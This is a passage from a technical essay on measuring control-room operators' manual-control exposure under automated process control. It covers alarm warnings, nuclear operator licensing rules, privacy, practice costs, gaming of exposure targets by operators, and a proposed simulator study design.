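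Warnings have to come early and be rare. In the experiment by Amazu and colleagues, an AI assistant helped participants respond faster to two simpler faults but had no clear benefit in the fault that set off a flood of alarms. A message about exposure would probably help even less once an upset had started. If the system warned operators on every shift, they would soon learn to ignore it.

Until it has been tested, an estimate of operator exposure is best used as a warning. It should not be able to change the plant's operating point or prevent a change. Engineers can still set a hard limit on model validity, because they can check validity against measurements.

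### Competence, privacy, cost and gaming

The most serious objection is that exposure is not competence. By this formula, the Texas City operators would have had high exposure to start-ups.

US rules for nuclear reactor operators handle this by combining hours with tests. Under eCFR's *Subpart F—Licenses*, power reactor operators stay active by working at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts per calendar quarter. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under a qualified operator's direction before resuming the job. In the formula, an hour has a weight of 1 in the current quarter and 0 afterwards, whether the controls were in manual or automatic.

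Under the same rules, the standard programme separately requires operators to carry out a list of actions, some every year and the rest every two years. The annual ones include start-ups, manual control of feedwater during start-up and shutdown, and the response to a loss of coolant. Operators can use a simulator for tasks that do not come up at the plant, provided that it behaves like the plant and has similar controls. They must also pass a written examination and an annual operating test. The regulator may approve a different programme based on a systematic analysis of training needs, but the examination and operating test still apply. Hours on shift help to determine who needs supervision, but they do not replace a test of what someone can do. A process plant could use exposure in the same way, to choose which operators to test and in which states.

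Exposure estimates also raise privacy concerns because they connect every valve movement to a named person. Managers could use them to compare operators, set pay or assign blame after an accident, and operators who expect this may avoid taking manual control when they should. Plants already monitor individuals for some purposes. For example, the pipeline rule requires companies to check at least once a year how much activity each person in the control room has to handle, to make sure that person has time to respond to alarms. That check is meant to protect operators from overload rather than to rank them.

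Reporting exposure by crew would help, unless a crew has only one person at the console. It might be better to let operators see and correct their own records, give the optimizer only a yes or no for the crew on shift, and not use the figures for discipline. Plants should agree on these limits with the workforce before collecting the data, and check local law on monitoring employees.

Manual practice also costs money. To keep exposure steady at E with a one-year half-life, an operator needs E × ln 2 hours of manual practice a year. For a 20-hour cut-off, that is about 14 hours per operator, or 70 hours for five operators. If manual operation loses $1,000 an hour in product and energy, the cost is $70,000 a year for one loop in one region. A plant could not afford this for every loop and region, so it would have to limit practice to the states where a failed takeover would do the most harm.

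Cheaper ways of giving operators exposure may work. Strobhar says the Center for Operator Performance plans to study simulators, short videos and questions sent to operators while advanced process control (APC) is running, and APC screens designed for operators instead of engineers. Until there are results, nobody knows how much exposure an hour of any of these provides.

Finally, operators can game an exposure target. An operator who needs 20 hours could leave the steam valve in manual for two quiet 12-hour nights and never move it. Counting valve movements instead of hours would prevent that, but would reward unnecessary movements. Logged actions can also mislead in other ways. In one example from Hu and colleagues, operators opened a valve in response to a low reading, but two of the alarms cleared because someone had changed the alarm limits. A plant is less likely to have these problems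 if it uses exposure to plan training and does not reward anyone for a high score.

### Testing exposure against data density

An exposure estimate is worth using only if it predicts operator performance better than data density does. Density has one value for each plant state, so it predicts that all operators will perform equally well in that state, whereas exposure also varies by operator. The clearest test therefore compares operators with different exposure who face the same problem in the same state.

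Engineers could run the test on a simulator:

1. Calculate every operator's exposure and fix the weights before anyone is tested.
2. Choose states where exposure and density disagree, such as B and C on the imaginary column.
3. Stop the optimizer without warning and ask the operator to explain what is happening, predict the next half-hour and control the plant by hand.
4. Have assessors who do not know the exposure figures score each part separately.

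A simple statistical model for the results is

log-odds of success = aₛ + b · log(1 + E)

Each state s has its own constant aₛ, which absorbs everything that is the same for all operators there, including how hard the state is and how much data the historian has on it. If b is clearly above zero, operators with more exposure do better in the same state, and data density cannot explain the difference. If b is close to zero, the exposure estimate adds nothing useful.

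Leaving out aₛ would make the test much less reliable. In one of the statistical models of the formaldehyde experiment, the estimated chance of success was 98% to 99% for the easiest fault and 22% to 52% for the hardest, depending on the support participants had. With differences that large, a measure could appear to work just because operators had more practice in easy states.

C would be especially informative because the estimate predicts almost no difference between veterans of the old campaign, who get 0.2 hours, and newcomers, who get none. If the veterans did much better and their general experience did not explain the gap, a one-year half-life would be too short or the age weight would need a floor. The engineers should therefore also compare exposure with simpler measures, such as years in the job or the date each operator last did the task, since the formula is unnecessary if the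 date works just as well.

The same test could help estimate the weight for automatic hours, because some operators will have mostly automatic hours and others mostly manual. Engineers could find the weight that best predicts the scores of half the operators and then check it on the other half.

A good result would not prove that practice caused the better performance, because supervisors may give difficult jobs to their best people. The cause matters little for a warning, which only has to identify crews likely to struggle, but it matters more if the plant plans to spend money on extra hand practice.

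One plant is unlikely to have enough operators to test whether exposure correlates with performance. A study needs about 85 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3, or about 29 for a correlation of 0.5. The imaginary column has five console operators, or ten if two in each crew take turns. Testing each operator in several states would help, but several plants would probably still have to pool their results, each using a simulator that behaves like its own unit.
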